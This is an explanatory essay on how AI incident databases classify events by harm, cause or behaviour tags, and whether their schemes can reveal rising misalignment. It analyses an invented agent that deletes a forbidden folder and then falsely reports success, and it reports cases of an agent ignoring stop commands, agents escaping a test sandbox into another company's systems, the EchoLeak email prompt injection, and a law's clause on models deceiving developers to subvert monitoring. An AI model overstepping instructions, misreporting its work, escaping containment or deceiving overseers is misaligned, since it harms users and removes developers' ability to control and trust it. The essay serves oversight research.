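# Should AI incident databases classify by cause, by harm or by tag?

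## What does it mean to classify an AI incident by cause, by harm or by tag?

An AI incident database is a collection of reports about events in which an AI system caused harm or came close to causing it. People keep these databases so that those who build, buy and regulate AI systems can learn from failures others have already suffered. When the Partnership on AI announced one such database in *When AI Systems Fail*, it named aviation as a model, saying that improvements prompted by incidents had cut deaths there eightyfold since 1970. But people can learn very little from several thousand reports until someone sorts them, usually by the harm done, by the cause, or by tags, which are labels for single features of an event.

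Suppose an accounting firm asks an AI agent (a program built on a language model that can act on a computer, unlike a chatbot, which only answers) to tidy a shared drive, and tells it not to touch a certain customer's files. The agent deletes that customer's folder, then reports that it has finished the job as instructed. The firm learns of the deletion two days later, when the customer calls.

A *harm scheme* sorts incidents by what they damaged and how badly. In this case the harm is data loss. The coder, meaning the person or language model that assigns the categories, needs to know only that the files are gone and roughly what they were worth. This suits an insurer, or a regulator who wants to know what AI failures cost and who pays. But the label doesn't depend on the prohibition. It would be the same if the firm had never mentioned the customer's files, or if a criminal had used an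 AI tool to wipe the drive.

A *cause scheme* sorts incidents by why they happened, and the story above fits at least three explanations. The firm may have given the agent excess permissions, since tidying a drive hardly requires the power to delete customer records. The agent may have been too weak for the job, so that it lost track of the instruction or confused two folders, and then mistakenly reported success. Or its aims may have been misaligned, so that it remembered the prohibition but gave priority to tidying the drive, and reported success because such reports had earned approval in training. The permissions were too broad in every case, so the explanations can also be true together. The firm's description of what happened would not show which explanations are correct.

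A *tag* labels one attribute of an incident and can be combined with any other tag. The invented event could be tagged "agent", "ignored instruction" and "false report". The last two are *behaviour tags*, which describe what the system visibly did but not why. A coder can justify them from the firm's instruction, the missing folder and the agent's closing message, without having to explain what happened inside the model.

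Any of these schemes can be *single-label*, which allows an incident exactly one category, or *multi-label*, which allows several. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) used both to compare AI incidents with the risks companies had disclosed to US investors. The language models that coded the incidents marked every type of harm shown in an incident's sources, but had to pick a single "risk type" out of 24. These risk types come from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks, and include both harms, such as loss of privacy, and causes, such as lack of capability.

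At least three of the 24 types would fit the invented event. The agent's report misled the firm, so the event could be classed as false information. The deletion arguably belongs under "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", which the codebook reserves for systems that act against their operators' or users' intent in pursuit of an objective. The deletion was also a failure at the task, which fits "lack of capability or robustness". A rule for close calls puts wrong actions under lack of capability, and its examples include "an agent deleting files". The rule exists to separate wrong actions from wrong information, so Allmendinger and colleagues probably did not intend it as a judgement about agents' goals. Even so, the event is counted under lack of capability, in the same category as a warehouse robot that punctured a can of bear repellent at an Amazon site in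 2018 and put 24 workers in hospital.

A *residual category* is a class that takes whatever fits nowhere else, even if it isn't named "other". Coders can apply such a category consistently. *Agreement* is how often independent coders give the same record the same label, and the two language models in the study reached 0.88 to 0.90 on risk type, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But coders who follow a clear rule will agree even if the rule doesn't separate the interesting cases. Single labels do have the advantage that each incident counts once, so the categories add up to the total, which isn't true when an incident can have four labels.

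### The main public databases

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, helped start the AI Incident Database (AIID), whose *Contact and Follow* page now names the Responsible AI Collaborative as steward. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an *incident* as an event of alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. *Near harm* means that the event could readily have caused harm but something outside the system stopped it. According to slides on the database from a May 2026 workshop at NIST, the US standards agency, the database uses the word "incident" because "accident" and "failure" exclude intentional harm and "hazard" does not describe an event.

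Volunteers who come across a news story, or less often a court filing or an academic article, submit it to AIID, and human editors decide what to do with it. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) counted 1,460 incidents in spring 2026, based on 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Atherton (2026) reported in *AI Incident Roundup* that the incident numbering had reached 1618 by the end of July.

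The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models sort the AI-related groups into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. A *hazard* is a circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident but has not yet. Another model then writes the title, summary and labels from three of the articles.

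This makes OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* by far the largest of the three. At the start of December 2026 it listed about 19,500 incidents and hazards. In the spring, more than a third of its 14,530 entries were hazards. Some of the incidents are duplicates, because the software groups articles about an event for only four days and may count a later article as a new event.

Charlie Pownall founded AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) in 2019. According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, it began as a private project on the reputational risks of AI. It is now an independent public-interest repository. Anyone can submit a case, and people review the submissions. Besides incidents, it includes controversies, such as a backlash against a system whose owner would not explain how it worked. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026),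 a study of how organisations respond to incidents, drew on 1,478 AIAAIC entries.

These totals cannot be added to get the number of incidents worldwide, because one event can appear in all three databases. Allmendinger and colleagues merged the records, removed the hazards, and counted 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026. AIID and AIAAIC together supplied 2,872 of them, and the other 6,129 came from the OECD's monitor alone.

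### Admitting, recording, classifying

The people running an incident database first decide whether an event belongs in it, then record the event, and then classify it. Discussions of classification often conflate these steps, although mistakes at different steps have quite different consequences.

The *entry test* is the rule that determines whether an event gets a record. Many events never reach it. Mengesha and colleagues describe a funnel in which somebody must detect the harm, recognise AI as the source, keep a record and pass it on to someone whose account the database will pick up. The invented accounting firm could fail at any of these steps. It might blame a trainee for the missing folder, or quietly restore a backup and tell no one.

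Recording means turning the sources into an entry. AIID stores the source documents, called *reports*, and a numbered incident, which an editor describes in about 500 characters. This free-text description is the *narrative*. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to leave out speculative motives and their own interpretation of anyone's intent. This is sound practice for a database of allegations, but an editor who is short of space could write "the agent deleted a customer's files" and omit that the agent had been told not to. Someone who later searched the narratives for ignored instructions would then miss the case.

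A coder assigns categories only after this. At the AI Incident Database, outside contributors do most of this work. Its *List of taxonomies* shows three contributed schemes, one for harms, one for technical causes and one from MIT with a part for each. According to the page, the contributors are responsible for their schemes. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that none of the schemes covers the whole database. The OECD's software, by contrast, attaches labels in the same automated run that produces the summary.

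Sidhu and colleagues distinguish between definitions and taxonomies. Conflicting definitions cause friction and eventually have to be reconciled, because in law they determine who must report what. Taxonomies can differ and coexist, since one can classify incidents by why they happened and another by what harm they did. Someone who dislikes a classification can also reclassify the records, as MIT's AI Incident Tracker does with AIID's. But nobody can reclassify an event that was excluded from the database, or recover a detail missing from both the narrative and the reports.

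### Misalignment, and a test for databases

*Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues aims, or uses methods, that its developer or user did not intend. This differs from simply failing at a task, as when a translation program gets a verb wrong. An agent that tidies a drive by deleting files it was told to keep may instead be competently pursuing an aim that nobody gave it.

Both can look alike from outside. The invented event resembles a real one, AIID's Incident 1542, from February 2026, in which an agent called OpenClaw reportedly tried to delete the emails of Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta AI, despite commands to stop. The agent may have overridden the commands or lost them somewhere in a long session, or the software that should have delivered them may have failed. To tell which happened, an investigator would want the agent's full logs and preferably a chance to run the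 episode again, but public reports seldom provide either.

Many events together can give better evidence of cause than a single event. If agents ignored prohibitions out of plain incompetence, their errors should go in both directions. Some would delete too much and others too little, and they would wrongly report failure about as often as success. Incompetence is a weaker explanation if agents mostly break the rules that stand between them and a finished job, and if their false reports nearly always overstate how well they did. It is weaker still if this pattern grows while the models get better at everything else. Reporting bias could produce some of the pattern, because customers complain about deleted files but rarely about an agent that was too careful. The pattern is therefore a *misalignment signal*, which is a reason to investigate but not proof.

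This suggests testing any scheme by whether someone searching the database or counting its incidents could notice that misaligned behaviour is rising. The standard is deliberately modest, since users only need to be able to notice the rise, and whoever investigates can diagnose it.

Searching a database's text and counting its labels can give different answers. In September 2026 the OECD monitor listed an event in which OpenAI's agents, during internal security tests, left their restricted environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The free text explaining why the event counts as an incident includes the word "misalignment", so a search for that word would find it. But the harm label is "Economic/Property", which the monitor also gave that week to a romance-scam syndicate in Taiwan, so a count by harm groups the two together. The monitor's field for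 how autonomously a system acted would separate them. According to the comparison in *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), neither the monitor nor AIAAIC has an explicit field for how an agent acted. The paper proposes a database with such fields.

A count can also rise for reasons unrelated to AI behaviour. According to Mengesha and colleagues, a raw total combines how readily people report incidents, how widely they use the systems, and how often a given amount of use leads to harm. The OECD's total grew by almost 2,500 in the eleven weeks to 1 December 2026, but we cannot tell from that figure alone which of these changed. At AIID, Atherton warns that clusters partly reflect what the editors happened to research. The summer 2026 batch contains a block of incidents from Kosovo because Atherton had noticed some election fakes there and worked backwards through the local press. Better categories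 would not have removed that distortion. But until a database separates ignored instructions from unrelated incidents, such as punctured cans of bear repellent, nobody can correct the trend in ignored instructions for reporting habits or wider use.

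## What does classifying by harm show, and which events does it miss?

AIID's main harm scheme comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. CSET's staff spent a year coding about 100 AIID incidents and developed the scheme as they did so, as Hoffmann and Frase explain in *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (2023). CSET left several definitions open, including the definition of AI, so that other organisations could adapt the framework. It then published a version for AIID with those definitions filled in.

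### The CSET framework

An AI harm in this framework has four elements: an entity that suffers, the harm (or a reasonable chance of it), an AI system, and a direct link between the system's behaviour and the harm. The entity can be a person, a company, a place or the natural environment. The AI need not be the only cause, but the harm must be one that would not have happened if the system had been absent or behaved differently. In 2017 a driverless metro train in Delhi hit a wall because staff had failed to apply the brakes after a maintenance check. This doesn't count as AI harm, because the train's AI had no part in the crash. The death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving Uber in Arizona in 2018 does count, because the car's software struggled to recognise jaywalkers as pedestrians and reacted late. The AI doesn't have to malfunction, so deepfake pornography also counts as AI harm.

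Harm can be tangible or intangible. Tangible harm is material, such as a broken arm or lost income, so an outsider can watch it happen and later confirm whether it occurred. Nobody can observe intangible harm directly, though its effects may be visible. If a child watches a violent video and cries, an onlooker can see the tears but not the harm, and the child could be harmed without crying.

Hoffmann and Frase suggest categories for both tangible and intangible harm. The tangible categories are bodily harm or danger, loss of money, and damage to things, from private property to infrastructure and the natural environment. The intangible categories are detrimental content such as misinformation, differential treatment, loss of privacy, and violations of human rights, civil rights or democratic norms. Both lists end with "Other", because new kinds of harm keep appearing. One incident can belong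 to several categories. For example, the Dutch tax authority used a risk model and wrongly accused thousands of families of benefit fraud. Many fell into debt, which is a financial loss, and the model flagged immigrant families disproportionately, which is differential treatment.

CSET also separates harm that occurred, a *harm event*, from harm that reasonably could have occurred, a *harm issue*. Its version for AIID adds the *near miss*, in which only luck or an unusual intervention prevented the harm. Suppose low sun stops a self-driving car from detecting a red light. If the car injures a pedestrian, that is a harm event. If the pedestrian jumps clear at the last second, it is a near miss, and if the junction is empty, it is a harm issue. The car makes the same mistake in all three cases, so the label depends on whether a pedestrian was there and was hurt. CSET used these levels only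 for tangible harm, because the reports in AIID often lacked the detail to show whether an intangible harm had happened or only might happen.

Two annotators coded each incident independently, colleagues reviewed their work, and CSET checked a random selection before publication. On the coding form, which appears on the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page, annotators first recorded whether there was any tangible loss, damage or injury, whatever its cause. They then recorded whether the incident involved an AI system, whether the system's behaviour clearly led to the outcome, and whether anyone could in principle identify the victim. These answers together determined the harm level.

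Other fields held context, such as the sector, the number of people injured and how closely a human was supervising the system. The form's only field on intent recorded whether a person had deliberately built or deployed the AI to do harm. No field recorded whether the system had disobeyed an instruction. For the invented accounting firm, whose agent deleted a customer's folder against orders, annotators could have entered a loss of property and an unsupervised system, but they could have recorded the prohibition only in the free-text notes.

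CSET reports that it coded nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024, when it discontinued the work. But *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reports that AIID's editors found 214 incidents with CSET harm classifications, and Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, puts the number at "more than 200". Even 300 would be only about a fifth of the incidents AIID held in spring 2026, and CSET did not choose its incidents at random. Its coding also ended before the agent incidents of 2026, such as OpenClaw's reported attempt to delete an alignment director's emails.

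The codes show who gets hurt. On the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* page, 43 incidents involve differential treatment by race and 21 by sex. All four parts of CSET's definition are met by 37 of the race incidents and 18 of the sex incidents. Someone campaigning against discriminatory software could use these figures without knowing what went wrong inside the systems, as long as they remembered that the figures count reported cases in a non-random sample.

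### Rating severity

CSET's first scheme, from 2021, had a severity field. Annotators rated 46 incidents negligible and 6 severe, according to the *CSETv0* page of the AI Incident Database (AIID). Hoffmann and Frase left severity out of the second scheme and planned to add it later. The scale now in use comes from a tool that Mylius (2025) described in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*. The tool uses a language model to rate every AIID incident in ten categories based on CSET's.

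The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* now has 13 categories. The new ones are psychological harm, child sexual exploitation and abuse, and epistemic harm, which roughly means damage to people's ability to know what is true. Each category has five severity levels, from Negligible to Catastrophic. The levels are relative to their category, so a mid-level privacy harm isn't necessarily as bad as a mid-level physical one.

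In the 2025 version, the model first summarised the reports and listed the harms, then rated their severity from structured information about the harms alone. Mylius withheld the reports' commentary from the second step because it had contributed to misclassifications. This was sensible, but it means the rating can hardly reflect how the system behaved. In spot checks, roughly 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two levels away from a human's, which is a lot on a five-level scale. According to the MIT AI Incident Tracker, the tool has since improved and agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, though the supporting article has not yet been published.

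The lowest severity level, "negligible", covers both trivial harm and no reported harm, so a near miss would presumably be rated negligible in all 13 categories, even if only luck had prevented a death. Anyone who ranks incidents by severity to decide what to investigate will find such cases at the bottom. The scale also applies to one incident at a time, so it leaves out harm that builds up across many events, such as job losses.

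### Why sort by harm?

Harm schemes suit people who work from news reports. Developers rarely publish how they built a system, so coders usually lack the technical details, but they can still establish that someone lost money. Coders also find it easier to agree on harm, though at CSET, annotators were most consistent about deaths and disagreed more often about intangible harm. For example, in 2020 an automatic camera at a Scottish football club kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people would say that the referee and the fans suffered emotional distress, and others that they were only annoyed.

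Victims and regulators also care about harm even when nothing malfunctioned. Hoffmann describes a Starbucks scheduling algorithm that matched staffing to expected customer numbers, as the company wanted, but left workers with erratic hours and unstable incomes. A database limited to AI failures might have excluded that case.

Harm categories such as injury and financial loss also don't need updating when AI methods change. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a scheme based on AI methods would be outdated by now if it had been designed before the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. Most incidents would now fall under "other".

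The categories are less useful for prevention, because the same injury can happen in many ways. Hoffmann therefore returned to AIID and sorted a random sample of 200 incidents by six "mechanisms" of harm, among them misuse, cyberattacks and failures of human oversight. The largest group, with 89 incidents, was "AI failures", which covers errors, malfunctions, worsening performance and biased output. The accounting agent would probably go there, alongside software in Arkansas that miscalculated home-care hours for more than 19% of the people in a Medicaid programme. These two failures need quite different remedies, because the agent didn't follow its instructions, while the Arkansas software used a formula that mishandled diabetes.

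The argument from observability is a good reason not to make coders guess at causes, but it does not count against behaviour tags, because the accounting firm can check its own instruction as easily as it can check that the folder is missing.

### Harm as the entry test

So far, harm has been a way to sort incidents that are already in the database. It also determines which events get in. In the October 2026 version of their guide, Atherton and McGregor give AIID's editors five questions:

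1. Was there a specific event?
2. Can the editor identify an AI system?
3. Did that system help to cause the harm?
4. Was there harm, or credible near harm?
5. Does at least one source support the essentials?

A general trend fails the first question. A leak of employee data from an AI company fails the third if a fault in ordinary access controls caused it. The accounting firm's missing folder would pass all five if the story became public. Atherton and McGregor list "unauthorized action" among the things editors should look for with chatbots and agents.

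The fourth question matters most here. The harm can be small, such as an unjustified account suspension, but it must go beyond ordinary inconvenience. For near harm, something outside the system must have stopped the event, as when a nearby worker cuts the power to a robot behaving dangerously. If the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, the event usually does not qualify, because a built-in safeguard contained it. The guide's presumptive exclusions include benchmark failures and model errors that stay inside testing and have no consequential use, as well as security demonstrations that harm nobody.

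For the accounting agent, these rules would work out roughly as follows:

| What happens when the agent tries to delete the folder | Likely treatment in AIID |
|---|---|
| It succeeds, and the customer loses the records | Incident |
| A passing employee notices and disconnects it in time | Near harm, and so an incident |
| A safeguard built into the agent blocks the deletion | Usually not near harm |
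| It deletes the folder from a test copy of the drive | Presumptively excluded |

The agent attempts the same thing in every row. The boundary between the second and third rows is less clear than it looks. Atherton and McGregor define an AI system broadly enough to include rules, human operators and workflows, so an employee assigned to watch the agent could count as part of the system or as an outsider.

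These rules exclude much of the early evidence of misalignment. Developers look for misaligned behaviour with tests and monitoring software, and what they catch this way usually won't qualify for entry. If the restricted environment had contained OpenAI's agents during internal tests, their attempt to break out and reach Hugging Face would probably have been excluded as a testing failure.

The exclusion can even reverse a trend. Suppose that agents attempt 100 forbidden deletions in one year and built-in safeguards stop half of them, leaving 50 that could become incidents. The next year agents make 300 attempts, but better safeguards stop 90%, leaving only 30. The database would show a 40% fall even though attempts had tripled. The fall would be correct as a measure of harm, and it would be due to the safeguards. But someone who used the count to judge whether agents had become more obedient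 would wrongly conclude that they had.

AIID editors can file reports of such material as *issues*, the database's term for harms that have yet to occur or be detected. In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) described a backlog of issues in the review queue and argued that these issues helped people understand where AI could do harm. But an issue gets no incident number, so it lacks the fields that go with one, such as the editor's summary and the names of the systems involved.

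CSET's framework also covers these events, since Hoffmann and Frase count failures found in development or testing as harm issues, but CSET's annotators could only code events that AIID had already accepted. AIID's entry test may also help explain why the Loss of Control Observatory, which looks for misaligned behaviour by AI systems in use, found few of its cases in AIID.

The editors have good reasons for setting the threshold where they do. Atherton and McGregor want to avoid one so high that only severe injuries count, or so low that every software defect becomes an incident. Benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI models, are designed to expose failures and produce thousands of them, too many for a small group of editors to write up. If contained failures counted, the total would largely reflect how much each company tests and publishes, so the most careful and open developers would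 look the worst. Outsiders would also struggle to check accounts of a company's internal tests, whereas harm often leaves a victim, a court filing or a bill.

These reasons justify keeping contained failures out of a count of harms, but don't rule out counting them separately. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries systematically record near misses, and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

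### What companies must report by law

AIID can only record events that become public. A law can require companies to report events that only they know about, but legislators have mostly defined reportable events by harm too.

The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) offers governments a common vocabulary. It is not a law, and the OECD leaves each jurisdiction to decide which events to cover. The EU's AI Act uses a narrower term, "serious incident". California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, uses "critical safety incident". The California law applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The table compares the wording of all three. The OECD and EU wording is as Sidhu and colleagues quoted it in July 2026, and the California wording is from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*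 (2025), a copy of the law in an online archive.

| | OECD: incident | EU: serious incident | California: critical safety incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Any injury or harm to health | Death or serious harm to health | Death or bodily injury, if it results from loss of control of a model or from unauthorised access to its weights; or a catastrophe |
| Critical infrastructure | Disruption | Serious and irreversible disruption | No separate clause |
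| Rights | Violations of human rights, or breaches of law protecting fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights | Breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights | No clause |
| Property and environment | Any harm, including to communities | Serious harm | Property damage above $1 billion, as part of a catastrophe |
| Harm that has not happened | A separate term, "hazard" | Not covered | Deception of the developer, under certain conditions |
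| Deadline | None | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

The OECD and the EU have nearly the same four headings, but the EU's version adds "serious" to three of them. The accounting firm's lost folder would be an OECD incident, as harm to property. It would probably fall short of "serious harm" under the EU's definition and far short of California's threshold. If a safeguard had blocked the deletion, the event could still be an OECD hazard. According to *OECD incident report definitions for AI incidents and related terms*, a summary by the British trade association techUK, the OECD's definition of a serious hazard covers the development of AI as well as its use. Of these terms, "hazard" therefore best fits contained misbehaviour. But companies don't have to report hazards to the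 OECD, and its monitor records a hazard only if the press covers it.

California's definition has four clauses, and three of them require actual harm. The first covers unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), or their alteration or removal, if this leads to death or injury. The second covers harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has come true. Such a risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident in which a model does one of several listed things, such as evading the control of its developer or user. The third covers loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury, so a model that escaped its developer's control and hurt nobody would not be reportable under this clause.

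Before the bill reached this wording, amendments made to address opponents' concerns narrowed some of its categories to incidents "that actually result in harm", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis from the month of enactment.

The fourth clause remained without a harm requirement. It covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. It is in effect a behaviour tag with legal force, because it classifies an event by what the model did and to whom. The deception must also occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

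The first condition is narrower than AIID's exclusion of testing. It would not exclude a case in which a model deceived its developer during a test of something else or during routine work inside the company. The second condition excludes far more. An agent that falsely tells an accounting firm that it followed instructions has deceived a user, not its developer, and does little to raise the risk of 50 deaths. Even when a model does deceive its developer, the developer, who would have to file the report, is the first to judge whether the episode reveals a greater risk of catastrophe. Members of the public can also report incidents to the state, but they are unlikely to know about this kind.

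New York has since adopted California's definition in the final version of its RAISE Act. According to Sidhu and colleagues, an earlier version had tied safety incidents to critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The change added a clause on deception that applies even when no harm has occurred.

None of these reports will go directly into the public databases. In California, companies report to the Office of Emergency Services, and their reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Each report must give the date, a short description, why the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of the model, so the office could count deception separately from injuries. From 1 January 2027, the office must send the legislature and the governor an annual summary with anonymised, aggregated information. AGORA's copy of the law does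 not require this summary to break incidents down by clause.

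## Can the cause of an AI incident be known well enough to classify by it?

To stop its agent from deleting another customer's folder, the accounting firm needs to know why the agent deleted this one, and the label "data loss" doesn't include that. If the permissions were too broad, the firm can quickly narrow them. If the agent lost track of its instructions, shorter jobs or a more capable model should help. But if the agent remembered the prohibition and deleted the folder anyway, a more capable model could make matters worse. Calling an incident misalignment is also a claim about cause, since it means that the system's aims or methods produced the harm. A scheme that never records causes can therefore include misaligned behaviour only under another name.

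Causes can also point to remedies that a record of harms alone would not suggest. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) analysed 499 publicly reported incidents and recorded the harm separately from the failure behind it. Most incidents came from how people used the systems, although the harm reached people other than the users. The study therefore called for prioritising non-technical measures.

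CSET tried to record causes in its first scheme, from 2021. On the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page, the most common "causative factor" is "specification", recorded in 45 of 100 incidents. Robustness was recorded in 35, and assurance, meaning that people could not adequately monitor or control the system, in 16. In 22 incidents the cause was unknown or unclear. "Specification" means that the system's behaviour did not match the true intentions of its designer or operator. This is very close to the usual definition of misalignment, but it also covers nearly every malfunction, including a translation program getting a verb wrong. The 45 incidents are therefore poor evidence of misalignment. The AI Incident Database no longer lists this scheme among its taxonomies.

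### Goals, Methods and Failures

The database's main scheme for technical causes is now Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF). Pittaras and McGregor, in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, accept that outsiders seldom know exactly what caused an incident. They propose a way to make educated guesses and show how much support each one has.

GMF consists of three linked lists. *Goals* are what the system was for, such as face recognition. *Methods* are how its developers built it, for example with a particular type of neural network. *Failures* are the technical reasons it went wrong. Annotators start with the goal, which is nearly always clear from news reports. They then infer the likely method from earlier incidents with the same goal and from expert knowledge. Finally, they use the goal and the method together to infer the likely failures.

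In one example, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man who had posted "good morning" in Arabic, because Facebook had translated it as "attack them". The system's goal was obviously translation. Annotators could compare the case with other translation errors, such as Google Translate's tendency to pair "he" with "hardworking", and draw on what experts know about translation software. They arrived at two failures, biased data and too little training data, without an explanation from Facebook.

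Annotators mark each label as "known" if it almost certainly applies, or "potential" if it probably does. They attach a snippet of text from the reports as evidence, which readers can check, and can add comments explaining their reasoning. If no existing label fits, they can add a new one.

Pittaras and McGregor first had experts apply the scheme to 41 incidents, about 12% of the database at the time. The experts assigned an average of 3.78 technical failures per incident and marked 51% of all their labels as only "potential". Labeling an incident took three to five minutes if the necessary labels already existed, and 20 to 30 if the annotator had to create some. By 2024, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, 188 incidents had GMF labels.

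The AI Incident Database's *GMF* page gives the five commonest failures of each kind:

| Known failure | Incidents | Potential failure | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization failure | 68 | Limited dataset | 26 |
| Unsafe exposure or access | 47 | Distributional bias | 25 |
| Lack of transparency | 42 | Generalization failure | 24 |
| Distributional bias | 39 | Incomplete data attribute capture | 20 |
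| Misinformation generation hazard | 36 | Underfitting | 15 |

None of these labels refers to a system pursuing the wrong objective. If such a label appears further down the list, annotators have applied it to at most 36 incidents as a known failure and at most 15 as a potential one.

The most common label, generalization failure, could also hide misaligned behaviour. It means, roughly, that a system fails to apply what it learned in training to new situations. One route to misalignment is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal its developers didn't intend. That is literally a generalization failure, so an agent with the wrong goal could get the same label as a car that can't recognise a snow-covered road sign.

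Looking up earlier incidents works well for failures that keep recurring, like translation errors, but it steers annotators towards causes that others have already found. The most common known goals in GMF are autonomous driving (37 incidents), face recognition (24) and chatbots (18), so someone annotating the accounting agent would find few good precedents.

GMF also covers only technical failures. *Lessons for Editors* points out that this leaves out many incidents in the database, such as deepfakes made with software that worked correctly. A misaligned agent is hard to classify this way, since every component may be working as built.

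### What "intentional" means

The causal taxonomy of the MIT AI Risk Repository asks simpler questions. It has three variables, and software developed by Mylius has assigned values for each to 988 incidents. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page gives these totals:

| Variable | Question | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | Whose decisions or actions were the main cause? | AI 699, human 281, other 8 |
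| Intent | Was the outcome an expected result of pursuing a goal? | Intentional 416, unintentional 560, other 12 |
| Timing | Did it happen before or after deployment? | Before 22, after 958, other 8 |

Someone looking for misalignment would naturally start with incidents marked "AI", "intentional" and "after deployment". The page does not show how many of its 988 incidents have all three values, but its totals put the number between 97 and 416. The maximum is 416 because only that many incidents are marked "intentional". The minimum is 97 because 289 incidents lack "AI", 572 lack "intentional" and 30 lack "after deployment", so at most 891 incidents lack at least one of the values.

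Even 97 is far too high a count of misalignment incidents. The same software also assigned each incident a risk type, and at most eight of the 97 can be under "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", so at least 89 must be about something else.

"Intentional" means the harm was an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, but the definition does not specify whose goal. Its example is an AI that somebody deliberately programmed to deceive or to show bias. The definition of "AI" as the responsible entity includes generating harmful content. A criminal's deepfake scam could therefore count as intentional harm by an AI, even though the software had no aim of its own. The database has 193 incidents of fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, and some of them are probably classified this way.

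Misaligned acts can also fall outside the combination. The accounting firm did not expect its agent to delete the folder, so a coder who takes the firm's point of view would choose "unintentional". A coder who blames the firm for granting too much access could choose "human", which covers improper use of AI. The OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during internal tests. This would probably count as "before deployment" because, under the taxonomy, a product is deployed once end users are using it.

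Some of this trouble comes from using the taxonomy for a new purpose. MIT designed it for risks already described in documents, and its variables record how a source *presents* a risk. An author who warns about deceptive AI usually makes clear whether a programmer or the AI would be doing the deceiving, but a news story about a missing folder often leaves it unclear whether a person or the AI was responsible.

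The six mechanisms of harm in Hoffmann's scheme for CSET also use the word "intentional", but there it clearly refers to people. Harm is intentional if a developer designed the system to cause it, a user misused the system, or an attacker interfered with the system. The unintentional mechanisms are AI failures, failures of human oversight, and *integration harm*, in which a working system causes harm because it doesn't suit the setting. Harm that an AI causes in pursuit of its own aims would therefore count as unintentional if no person wanted it, almost certainly as an AI failure. Coders can assign several mechanisms, so they might add a failure of human oversight if someone should have been watching the system.

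This suits Hoffmann's purpose of directing remedies at the people who can apply them, but it groups misaligned agents with faulty facial recognition and biased risk scores.

Hoffmann's results also show that public reports often leave human intent unclear. In 48 of the 200 sampled incidents, Hoffmann could not tell whether somebody had misused an ordinary model or built one to do harm. When it was unclear whether developers had foreseen a harm or failed to consider it, Hoffmann assumed by default that it was unintentional. Reports that leave people's intentions this unclear are unlikely to reveal a model's aims.

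### Misaligned or incapable?

Poor capability, misaligned aims and loose permissions could each explain what the accounting agent did, and so could bad instructions. The manager may have mentioned the prohibition in a message the agent never received, or written "leave the old customer files" and meant "leave them alone", while the agent took it to mean "leave them out". Whichever explanation is right, the folder is gone, and a reporter who interviews the firm would hear much the same story.

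Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, mention a real case that is just as hard to interpret. A user gave an agent access to a computer, and the agent made changes nobody had intended, which left the machine unusable. That outcome doesn't help determine whether the agent misunderstood the task, lacked the skill to make changes safely, or understood that it was going beyond its instructions.

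The same problem came up with EchoLeak, a security flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office software. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data. Ezell and colleagues could not determine from public information alone why Copilot complied. It may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests, or it may have identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. Only the second explanation would suggest that Copilot had the wrong priorities. The public advisories leave out the details needed to tell which is correct.

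Editors of the AI Incident Database often lack the facts they need to identify an incident's cause. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* distinguishes facts that are *unavailable* to editors from facts that are *unattainable*. An unavailable fact may be known to someone, such as a developer who has the logs but hasn't published them. An unattainable fact can't be recovered by anyone, perhaps because the system never logged it or someone destroyed the record. A law requiring companies to report incidents would help with unavailable facts, but some unattainable ones would remain.

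The editors think it may be impossible to establish causality, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the system had behaved differently. When an incident lasts for months, developers may also replace the model or change its safeguards, so the failure that started the harm may differ from the one that kept it going.

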